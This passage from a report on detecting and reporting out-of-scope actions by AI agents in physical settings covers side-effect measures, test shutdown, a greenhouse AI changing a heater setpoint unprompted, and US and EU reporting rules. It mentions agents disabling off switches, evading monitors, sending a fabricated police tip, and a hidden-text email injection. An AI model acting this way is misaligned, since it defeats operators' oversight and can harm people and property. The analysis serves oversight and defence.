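ArmedAgent and RoboHarm count harmful outcomes, but a warning system also needs to count harmless effects that the task didn't call for. Suppose a greenhouse robot carrying a pot to the far bench pushes a heater aside to get through. If nothing breaks, a test of harm records no problem, even though the robot moved the heater without permission and might push one against a plastic sheet next time.

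Some robot benchmarks come closer to what a monitor needs. *RoboPRO* (2026) measures significant changes to objects that aren't part of the task and the force between the arm and its surroundings. *OopsieVerse* (2026) scores physical damage separately from success in 32 simulated household tasks. Most of these tasks can be done in an easy way that risks damage or a safer way that takes more care. Another benchmark, SafeManip, converts a simulated run into a sequence of facts and checks them against rules on matters such as contamination and the safe release of objects, according to *SafeStage* (2026).

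Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that all nine models tested by the company Artificial Analysis earned full marks for walking a simulated humanoid robot through a warehouse without moving the packages. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once, though they had been told it was fragile. Avoiding an object and handling one are different skills, so a greenhouse robot should pass tests of both.

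A simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can measure such changes exactly. But someone still has to decide which objects and changes matter. Two formal measures of side effects are designed to work without a complete list of these.

### Counting the options that an action removes

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many future states an agent's action puts out of reach. A state is a complete description of the environment, such as the robot's position and the condition of every plant. Relative reachability compares the current state, s_t, with a baseline state, s′_t, which is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing:

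d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The sum runs over all states s, and |S| is their number. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach s at all and 0 if it can't, so d is the share of states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. During training, the agent's reward falls by β × d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

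Suppose a robot has to bring water from a tap to some tomatoes. The direct route takes one step but crushes a tray of seedlings, while a detour through the aisle takes two steps. The robot earns 1 point on arrival, and each step after the first multiplies that reward by 0.9. Without a penalty for damage, the direct route is worth 1 and the detour 0.9, so the robot crushes the seedlings.

The robot can be in three places (tap, aisle or tomatoes) and the tray can be intact or crushed, which gives six states. The robot can reach all six while the tray is intact, but only three once it is crushed. Relative reachability is therefore 3/6, or 0.5, for the direct route and 0 for the detour. The direct route is now worth 1 − 0.5β, so the robot takes the detour if β is greater than 0.2, without needing a specific rule about seedlings.

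An older measure considers only whether the agent can return to the baseline. It gives the same maximum penalty whether a robot crushes one tray or a hundred, so after the first tray, the robot has no incentive to avoid crushing the rest. With relative reachability, the penalty grows with each crushed tray because more states become unreachable.

### Counting the goals that an action affects

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their example is a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its reward badly. They can correct the reward, but that won't repair the equipment. The designers therefore give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, and it pays a penalty for changing how well it could achieve them:

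Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Here a is an action in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the total future reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i after that action. R is the reward for the actual task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Scale is the sum of the Q values for doing nothing, so the result doesn't depend on the units.

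The watering robot could have two auxiliary goals, keeping the tray intact and standing by the tomatoes. Each goal earns 1 point for every step on which the robot meets it, and points lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay. A goal met from the next step onwards is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and a goal met from one step later is worth 9.

| Robot's action at the tap | Tray intact | Standing by the tomatoes |
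|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 9 |
| Cross the tray | 0 | 10 |
| Enter the aisle | 10 | 9 |

Crossing the tray changes the first value by 10 and the second by 1, so the penalty is 11, or 0.58 when divided by a scale of 19. Entering the aisle has no penalty, and the second step of the detour has a scaled penalty of 1/19, or about 0.05. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the direct route is worth 1 − 0.67 × 0.58 ≈ 0.61. The detour is worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.67 × 0.05) ≈ 0.87, so the robot takes the detour and avoids the seedlings.

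The penalty covers gains as well as losses in what the agent can achieve, because an agent can gain by avoiding shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. It therefore also applies to harmless gains, such as reaching the tomatoes sooner. Counting gains is also useful for early warning. If a greenhouse AI acquires a key to the heater controller, it can achieve more than before, so the measure behind the penalty rises before the AI uses the key.

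Turner and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares. The auxiliary goals didn't have to resemble what the designers wanted. As few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, apparently because many goals depend on the same conditions. The simplest version failed when the agent could disable its own off switch, because the formula compares only a single step and the main consequence came later.

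### Choosing what to compare with

Both measures depend on the baseline. If the agent compares the present with the starting state, it has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant in which the agent takes a dish off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. A greenhouse robot with this baseline might stop a worker from picking tomatoes.

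A baseline in which the agent has never acted creates a different problem. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. Both research groups therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step, so that the agent is penalized only once for each change. The greenhouse test that withholds the AI's output at random uses measurements to estimate the result of a similar comparison.

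Comparing one step at a time can miss delayed effects. If an AI raises the greenhouse's minimum temperature setting in May, the air temperature may not change until October, and by then the new setting is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues address this by simulating what would happen after each action if the AI then did nothing. In this example, the simulation would have to run from May to October.

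### From a penalty to a warning

Neither formula accounts for whether the operator permitted the action. If an AI that may only advise raises the setpoint from 16 to 17 °C, the simplest form of relative reachability gives a penalty of zero because the AI can lower it again. Turner and colleagues' measure gives a small penalty. With one auxiliary goal of staying at 16 °C and another of staying at 17 °C, each value changes by 1, so the scaled penalty is 2/19, or about 0.11, compared with 0.58 for crushing the seedlings. The grower's monitor should still report the unauthorised setpoint change, even though it scores lower than a large change he may have ordered, such as clearing a bed of old plants.

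A monitor could use a list of authorised actions and effects to decide whether to raise an alarm, and a side-effect measure to decide how urgent the alarm is. It should wake the grower for an unauthorised change that removes many options, but could wait until morning to report one he can easily reverse.

Either measure is difficult to calculate for a real greenhouse, because ten devices with ten settings each have ten billion combinations, even before counting the possible states of the plants and the weather. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends this line of work to agents that seek power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses more practical problems with the original method, which it criticises for requiring the best possible value of every auxiliary goal, offering no principled way to choose λ, and giving no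 guarantee about how often violations occur.

The newer method accepts other scoring functions in place of those values and adjusts λ while the system runs. It uses conformal methods, statistical techniques that set a threshold from past errors, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee suits frequent, minor events, such as a robot nudging pots, but is less reassuring for a rare event that destroys a whole crop, because the grower can't average that loss over many crops.

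### When to stop a test

A test can itself cause out-of-scope action, as the July exercise at the UK AI Security Institute did. Lu (2026) argues in *Safe AI Evaluation* that this risk is hard to avoid because an agent that fails at a task may look for another route, and evaluators sometimes relax safeguards on purpose to see what it would do. Lu proposes a second boundary around the test that stays in force when the inner safeguards are off. For a robot arm, this could be a cage and a force limit that the agent can't change.

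Within that boundary, evaluators may let an expected failure continue to study it. They must stop the test if it could affect real people or outside systems, if it exceeds the agreed limits, or if they can no longer monitor it adequately. When people or outside systems are at risk, evaluators shouldn't wait for several supervisors to agree before stopping the test.

The RoboDojo team stopped its real trials after commands had already damaged hardware. A limit on contact force could have ended a trial at the first hard collision, though it would also have ended some harmless trials. A person standing nearby can sometimes stop a robot by hand, though this wouldn't suit a heavy industrial arm. In an experiment described by Anthropic, a robot followed its instructions and ran towards a team of programmers, and the organiser grabbed it and switched it off before it caused any damage.

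Switching off the agent may not stop what it has started. A program may keep running, a scheduled command may still be waiting, or a device may act because it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Lu therefore recommends keeping a protected record of everything the agent starts or delegates. When the test has to stop, a controller uses this record to cancel tasks, disable schedules and withdraw access. A separate verifier then checks that nothing is still running, without delaying the stop.

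The order of these steps matters for physical equipment. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops, so a greenhouse test on a cold night needs its fallback heater controller ready from the start. A robot arm may drop the pot it is holding if its power is cut, so the stop procedure should specify where the arm puts the pot down.

Lu presents these measures as design patterns and doesn't report a trial of them. She also points out that a shutdown may not reverse an effect that has already crossed the outer boundary. In physical tests, effects inside the boundary may also be irreversible. For example, stopping an incubator's controller doesn't revive overheated cells. Evaluators should therefore use only equipment, plants and samples whose loss they can accept.

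## What do incident-reporting rules require, and do they cover physical action?

Several laws require companies to report AI incidents, but most apply only after an injury or a loss, so they may not cover an AI that moves a heater without permission and causes no harm. In October 2026, US agencies published guidance on whom evaluators should tell when they stop a test because a robot has broken something.

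### The US practices of October 2026

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* on 16 October 2026. Its full title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September, requires agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI. The order's text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, doesn't require changes to earlier regulations, so anyone searching federal documents for rules on AI incidents now needs to use both terms.

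The guidance is voluntary. The Vanguard USA reports that it mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. It may also apply to deployers, such as a grower with an AI in his greenhouse.

According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures can be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the task's scope or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

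Neither definition mentions harm, so a near-miss is an event that came close to a loss of control, whether or not it came close to injuring anyone. If a filter blocks the greenhouse AI's attempt to raise the setpoint, the event may be a near-miss. If the heater carries out the command, the event may be a control incident even if the tomatoes thrive, depending on whether a few degrees count as "significant". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm. The same temperature rise could therefore be an incident under the US definition and at most a hazard under the OECD's, which makes it risky to compare counts from the two.

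The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, for example when an AI agent breaks into another company's server.

Their examples from outside cybersecurity include an agent that manipulates physical actuators in unauthorised ways, so the definition clearly covers heaters and valves. The other three examples are communicating with outsiders without authorisation, exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, and making unauthorised financial transactions. An agent could also change conditions in a greenhouse in any of these ways, by messaging the night worker, exploiting an installer's mistake with the network account or ordering a stronger heater. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent an unauthorised, fabricated tip to the police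 in Philadelphia, which according to TechRadar went undetected for 72 days. If an officer acted on such a tip, the agent would have a physical effect without using an actuator.

### The ten practices and a heater

The agencies group the practices into five stages: prepare (1 and 2), detect (3 and 4), respond (5 and 6), recover (7) and report (8 to 10). In brief, they ask an operator to:

1. limit what agents can reach, and build ways to stop them quickly
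2. prepare staff through drills, severity scores and risk assessments
3. monitor the model, harness, host and network for unexpected activity
4. test the monitors, and keep agents away from them and their logs
5. collect, keep and analyse evidence
6. shut down unwanted activity and withdraw the access behind it
7. verify and strengthen containment before restarting
8. inform affected parties and work with them
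9. notify the government
10. share information with the public where appropriate

Most of this applies to a greenhouse. The agencies tell operators to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, which here would include an installer's mistake. They also want operators to check, for instance by replaying the incident, that the improved controls would have caught it. The grower could do this by sending the same command from the same account, either in a spare greenhouse or with the heater's power disconnected.

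The evidence they want operators to keep is digital: model weights, test environments, logs, reasoning text, and rejected actions and tool calls. For a physical incident, the grower should add the heater controller's log, the independent thermometer's readings and the fuel meter's readings. Without them, an investigator could work out what the AI requested but not how warm the air became.

After an incident, an operator is instructed to automatically shut down the affected agent's activity and pause similar agents. This needs more care when the agents control physical equipment. If a supplier's AI runs the heating in 1,000 greenhouses, the supplier would have to confirm that each greenhouse has a working fallback controller before stopping the AI.

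If an incident occurs during training, the agencies recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect later. For example, if the developer penalises the greenhouse AI each time a monitor detects it moving the heater, the AI may learn to leave the heater alone or to move it only when the monitor is offline, because both avoid the penalty.

### When someone else planted the instruction

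Suppose a seed merchant's email contains hidden text that tells the greenhouse AI to raise the heater to 20 °C, and the AI does so, although it is only permitted to advise. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Under the US definition, the resulting action counts as instructed, so it isn't a control incident in itself. The same applies if someone has built a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour, into the model. If the AI had raised the heater without any such text, the action would have been uninstructed.

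A monitor at the heater can't distinguish these two cases, because in both the controller receives the value 20 from the AI's account, the heater comes on, and the air warms by the same amount.

Prompt injection is excluded because it makes the AI system the target of an attack rather than the source of the incident, and established cybersecurity procedures already deal with attacks. The new category is for agents that depart from their task on their own. Eurasia Review adds that different causes may need different investigations even when the results look alike. After an injection, the grower has to find out who sent the email and block similar ones. After an uninstructed action, the developer has to examine the model, because it might do the same thing in every other greenhouse. Counting both together would also hide how often agents exceed their scope unprompted.

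A security company executive writing in TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot. The criticism is stronger for alarms than for statistics, because a grower needs to know immediately that the heater has been adjusted without permission, whoever prompted it. A monitor should therefore raise the alarm when it detects an unauthorised effect and leave the cause open until someone has investigated.

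To determine the cause, an investigator needs to see what the AI read before it acted. If the harness log records tool calls but not the emails, web pages and documents the AI read, it can show that the AI turned up the heater, but not whether the AI was following instructions hidden in that material. A company would probably rather blame an unknown attacker than its own model, so it makes sense to treat an action as uninstructed until someone finds the hidden instructions.

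Some cases fit neither description well. Suppose the AI reads on a gardening website that tomatoes do well at 20 °C at night and sets the heater to that temperature. The advice came from neither the operator nor an adversary, so the action is uninstructed under the definition's wording. If a planted message tells the AI only to list the heater's settings and the AI also changes one, only the listing was instructed. A report should describe the two actions separately.

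### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has two sets of reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include those for certain sensitive uses and safety components of some regulated products. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

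Article 73 has little practical effect yet because it depends on the rules for high-risk systems. An amending law of July 2026 postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as running critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules.

Under a separate set of duties, the EU already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how its signatories should do this. It covers similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights to another computer.

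California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the models that take the most computing power to train) to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Two of these are loss of control of a model and theft of its weights, each reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which doesn't require any harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's definition but has a shorter reporting deadline.

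Two older US systems cover equipment that moves or treats people, whether or not it contains AI. Medical device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, under a standing order that it last amended in June 2025.

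| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US practices of October 2026 | Organisations training or evaluating agents | None in law, because the practices are voluntary | NIST and NSA | **Loss of control without harm**, including near-misses |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | **Harm**, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
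| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | EU AI Office | **Harm**, plus some **loss of control without harm**, such as a model copying itself out |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | **Harm**, plus **loss of control without harm** if the model deceives its developer |
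| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California |
| US medical-device reporting | Manufacturers; hospitals for deaths and serious injuries | 30 days for manufacturers; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | FDA | **Harm**, or a malfunction that could seriously harm someone next time |
| US crash-reporting order | Companies that NHTSA names | 5 days for the most serious crashes; monthly for lesser ones | NHTSA | **Harm**, including minor damage to property |

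The deadlines leave little time for proving cause. Article 73 requires a provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at the latest 15 days after it learns of the incident. The greenhouse test that withheld the AI's output at random took a little over eight days, so its result would arrive in time for a 15-day deadline but not for a 72-hour one. A provider can meet the deadline by filing an incomplete report and completing it later. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. A supplier who retrained the greenhouse AI the next morning could destroy the best evidence of why it moved the heater.

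S. 2938, a Senate bill from September 2025, would set up a federal programme to test the most heavily trained AI systems. It has a broader definition of a loss-of-control scenario, which includes a system operating beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. This is close to this report's definition of out-of-scope action. But the bill is only a proposal, and the programme would test systems before deployment instead of collecting reports from growers. According to The Vanguard USA, another Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

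### A warm night and no lost crop

In the earlier case of the installer's mistake, the advisory AI raised the heater's setpoint from 16 to 20 °C. Suppose this happens at two in the morning. The grower notices at breakfast and lowers the setpoint again. The tomatoes are unharmed, and nobody was in the building.

Under the US practices, this could be a control incident because the agent manipulated an actuator without instruction and exploited a human error. The grower could describe the event to NIST and the NSA but isn't required to, and someone running a tomato nursery may never see a document about training and evaluation.

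Article 73 wouldn't apply even after the postponed dates. An AI that advises a tomato grower is probably not high-risk, because its failure wouldn't endanger people or a public heating supply. Nothing suffered serious harm, either. If the whole crop had died, the loss might have counted as serious harm to property, but Article 73 would still apply only if the system were high-risk.

The EU code and the two state laws apply to the company that developed the underlying model. That company wouldn't have to report the warm night, because there was no serious harm and the model didn't copy itself anywhere or deceive its developer. It might have to report in California if the greenhouse AI ran on a frontier model and a worker burned his hand on a pipe that should have been cold. Even a minor injury could meet the wording of California's law if the incident counted as loss of control, and the developer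 would then have 15 days after discovering the incident to report it. But the developer might never discover it, because it can see the model's tool call but not its effects in the greenhouse.

The FDA and NHTSA have no authority over a tomato greenhouse, but the device rule would be the most useful one to copy because reporting depends on what could happen if a malfunction recurred. If the fault from the warm night recurred on a frosty night and the AI chose a setpoint that was too low, the plants could die, so a greenhouse version of the rule would probably cover the original fault. The crash order is a less useful model because a driverless car that leaves its permitted area and returns without touching anything has had no crash to report.

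Even the device rule has a gap. In the earlier example, a hospital assistant shortened an insulin setting. The pump worked exactly as set, so it arguably didn't malfunction, and if the patient noticed in time, there was no injury. Whether anyone had to report the incident could then depend on whether the assistant itself counted as a medical device.

So none of these rules would require anyone to report the warm night. The grower's best option is to tell his supplier, and whether the supplier must pass the report on depends on their contract. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop identified the same weakness more broadly and called for stronger contract terms on incident notification, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

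NIST may later fill part of the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that may cause harm. An incident in which an AI moved a heater by itself would fit better there than in a document about cyberattacks. But the guide would still not be binding, and NIST's earlier report on monitoring deployed AI had no category for physical effects.

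### Why harmless events are worth reporting

Near-misses usually outnumber disasters, so reporting them can reveal a pattern sooner. Suppose the same AI advises 1,000 greenhouses and adjusts the heater in each one without permission once every ten years on average, which makes 100 such events a year. If one in 100 kills a crop, an authority that accepts only reports of lost crops will get about one report a year. If it also accepts reports of harmless events, and growers notice and report only a tenth of them, it will get about ten reports a year, and the first will arrive after about five weeks on average.

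One report could be a local mistake, so the authority might wait for a second report before it investigates. If the events are independent, the chance of at least two reports within three months is about 71% with near-miss reporting, but under 3% with reports of lost crops alone. The lower figure assumes that every grower who loses a crop recognises that the AI was responsible, and it would be lower still if some did not.

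Deployers, the companies that use an AI system, matter most for this kind of reporting. As TechRadar points out, an AI developer can see what its agents said and which tools they called, but only the deployer can see what those calls did. This is even truer of equipment, because the only instruments that measure its physical effects, such as a greenhouse thermometer, are at the deployer's site. Yet the laws in the table place their main duties on developers and manufacturers. Once Article 73 takes effect, deployers of high-risk systems will also have to inform the provider of serious incidents, but not of harmless ones.

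An agent's victims may know even less, and third parties may hear nothing for months. TechRadar counts roughly 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. The October practices advise operators to inform anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that weren't its final target, but contain no corresponding advice for the third parties themselves.

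Eurasia Review proposes a short incident record with a fixed structure. Organisations and countries could share these records even if their laws differ. The table applies the record's fields to the warm night and adds two final rows for physical action.

| Field | Entry for the warm night |
|---|---|
| Assignment and tools | Advise on climate; read three sensors; write access to the heater by mistake |
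| Action beyond the assignment | Raised the setpoint from 16 to 20 °C at 02:00 |
| Evidence | Heater controller's log, harness log |
| Detection and containment | Grower noticed at 07:00, restored 16 °C and withdrew write access |
| Effect on others | None found |
| Conditions for restarting | Same command from the same account now fails |
| Measured physical change | 3.8 °C on an independent thermometer |
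| Cause | No planted text found in the previous day's inputs |

Eurasia Review also recommends that reports separate what an agent did from what investigators suspect it intended. A report would record "raised the setpoint" as an action and treat "tried to make the tomatoes flower early" as a hypothesis, even if the AI itself offers that explanation.

### Volume, liability and exposed weaknesses

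Near-miss reporting can easily produce more reports than an authority can read. The supplier with 1,000 greenhouses in the earlier example would get more than a million false alarms a year. A workable rule would require a report only when a person has confirmed that a device accepted an unauthorised command, or that a safeguard stopped one that could have done serious harm. Repeated events with the same cause could go into one report.

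The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. If twice as many growers install a monitor, reports may double even though the AI behaves as before. A supplier that looks hard for problems will also appear worse than one that doesn't. An authority should therefore use near-misses to find causes, and shouldn't rank suppliers by how many they report.

Liability is harder to deal with. The National Law Review expects the new US definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, in which each side may have to hand over relevant documents. If a supplier reports a harmless heater movement in March and the same fault kills a crop in May, the March report shows that the supplier already knew about it. The October practices don't address which investigation documents a company may keep confidential, and the National Law Review suggests having a lawyer direct investigations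 where appropriate. That protects the company but could delay information that other operators need.

Aviation offers a partial solution. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime. In a similar system for AI, companies would need to report to a body that doesn't punish them. The system shouldn't excuse a supplier that keeps reporting the same heater fault without fixing it.

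Reports can also expose weaknesses. A public notice that a heater controller accepts commands from any account in the wrong network group would help attackers find other greenhouses with the same mistake. Eurasia Review recommends confidential technical reports for regulators and affected operators, combined with public summaries of what happened, what followed and what the operator changed. California already exempts developers' incident reports from its public-records law. But confidentiality can keep other growers from learning about a fault and checking their own controllers for it.

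The industry's view appears in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), workshop slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The forum distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions, from incident reporting, which is formal notification to an authority within a deadline. It warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report, and against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. AI developers have an obvious interest in fewer duties, but the first warning is reasonable. If telling another company about a near-miss could trigger a 72-hour reporting deadline, many developers would keep it to themselves. Short deadlines are easier to deal with, since developers can file a brief first report stating that the cause is still unknown.

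The forum also warns that a duty to report doesn't replace the ability to respond. On the frosty night of the wrong command, the seedlings had only three hours to live, so a 24-hour reporting deadline would have been too long to save them, and the report could only have helped other nurseries.

Protected logs, independent evaluations and careful reports also require money and expertise, which is a problem for small operators. Eurasia Review suggests common templates, shared test facilities and narrow disclosure rules. In the greenhouse, the supplier could fill in most of the record automatically from its own logs, so the grower would only have to add the thermometer reading and confirm what he had authorised.

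### Japan's two criteria

Incident reports depend on what an operator could see and stop. The Japanese AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) bases its framework for AI incident response, AI-IRS, on these two abilities. It assumes that incidents are inevitable, so organisations need to detect them and limit the damage as well as prevent them. It argues that existing frameworks such as SP 800-61 don't adequately cover AI systems when nobody can observe the reasons for their decisions or control their abnormal behaviour.

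It therefore adds observability (the ability to see what a system is doing) and controllability (the ability to contain it) as criteria for evaluating the system. Without them, an organisation may not know how far an incident has spread, may be unable to account for it, and may suspend far more than necessary.

The warm night example shows how the criteria work together. If the supplier can see only that an AI changed a heater somewhere, it may have to shut down all 1,000 greenhouses. If it can see which accounts have write access and which of those have sent commands, it might find that the installer made the same mistake in only 12 greenhouses. But knowing this helps little if the supplier can only turn off the AI everywhere. With finer control, it could withdraw write access in those 12 greenhouses while the AI kept reading the sensors and advising the growers.

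Participants in the NIST workshop reached a similar conclusion about containment. Isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can use several tools and services, so they discussed withdrawing the agent's permissions. This isn't quite enough for physical equipment, because a heater, for example, keeps the last setpoint it received. A test of controllability should therefore check whether the operator can restore the old setting and how long the air takes to return to its normal temperature.

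Both criteria are more useful for judging a system before an incident than for deciding whom to notify afterwards. In its summary of the framework, Japan AISI says it isn't offering a list of best practices, and it addresses policymakers as well as managers and incident-response teams. Growers could still use the criteria to ask a supplier how soon they would see an unauthorised heater command and whether they could reverse it without switching off everything else.
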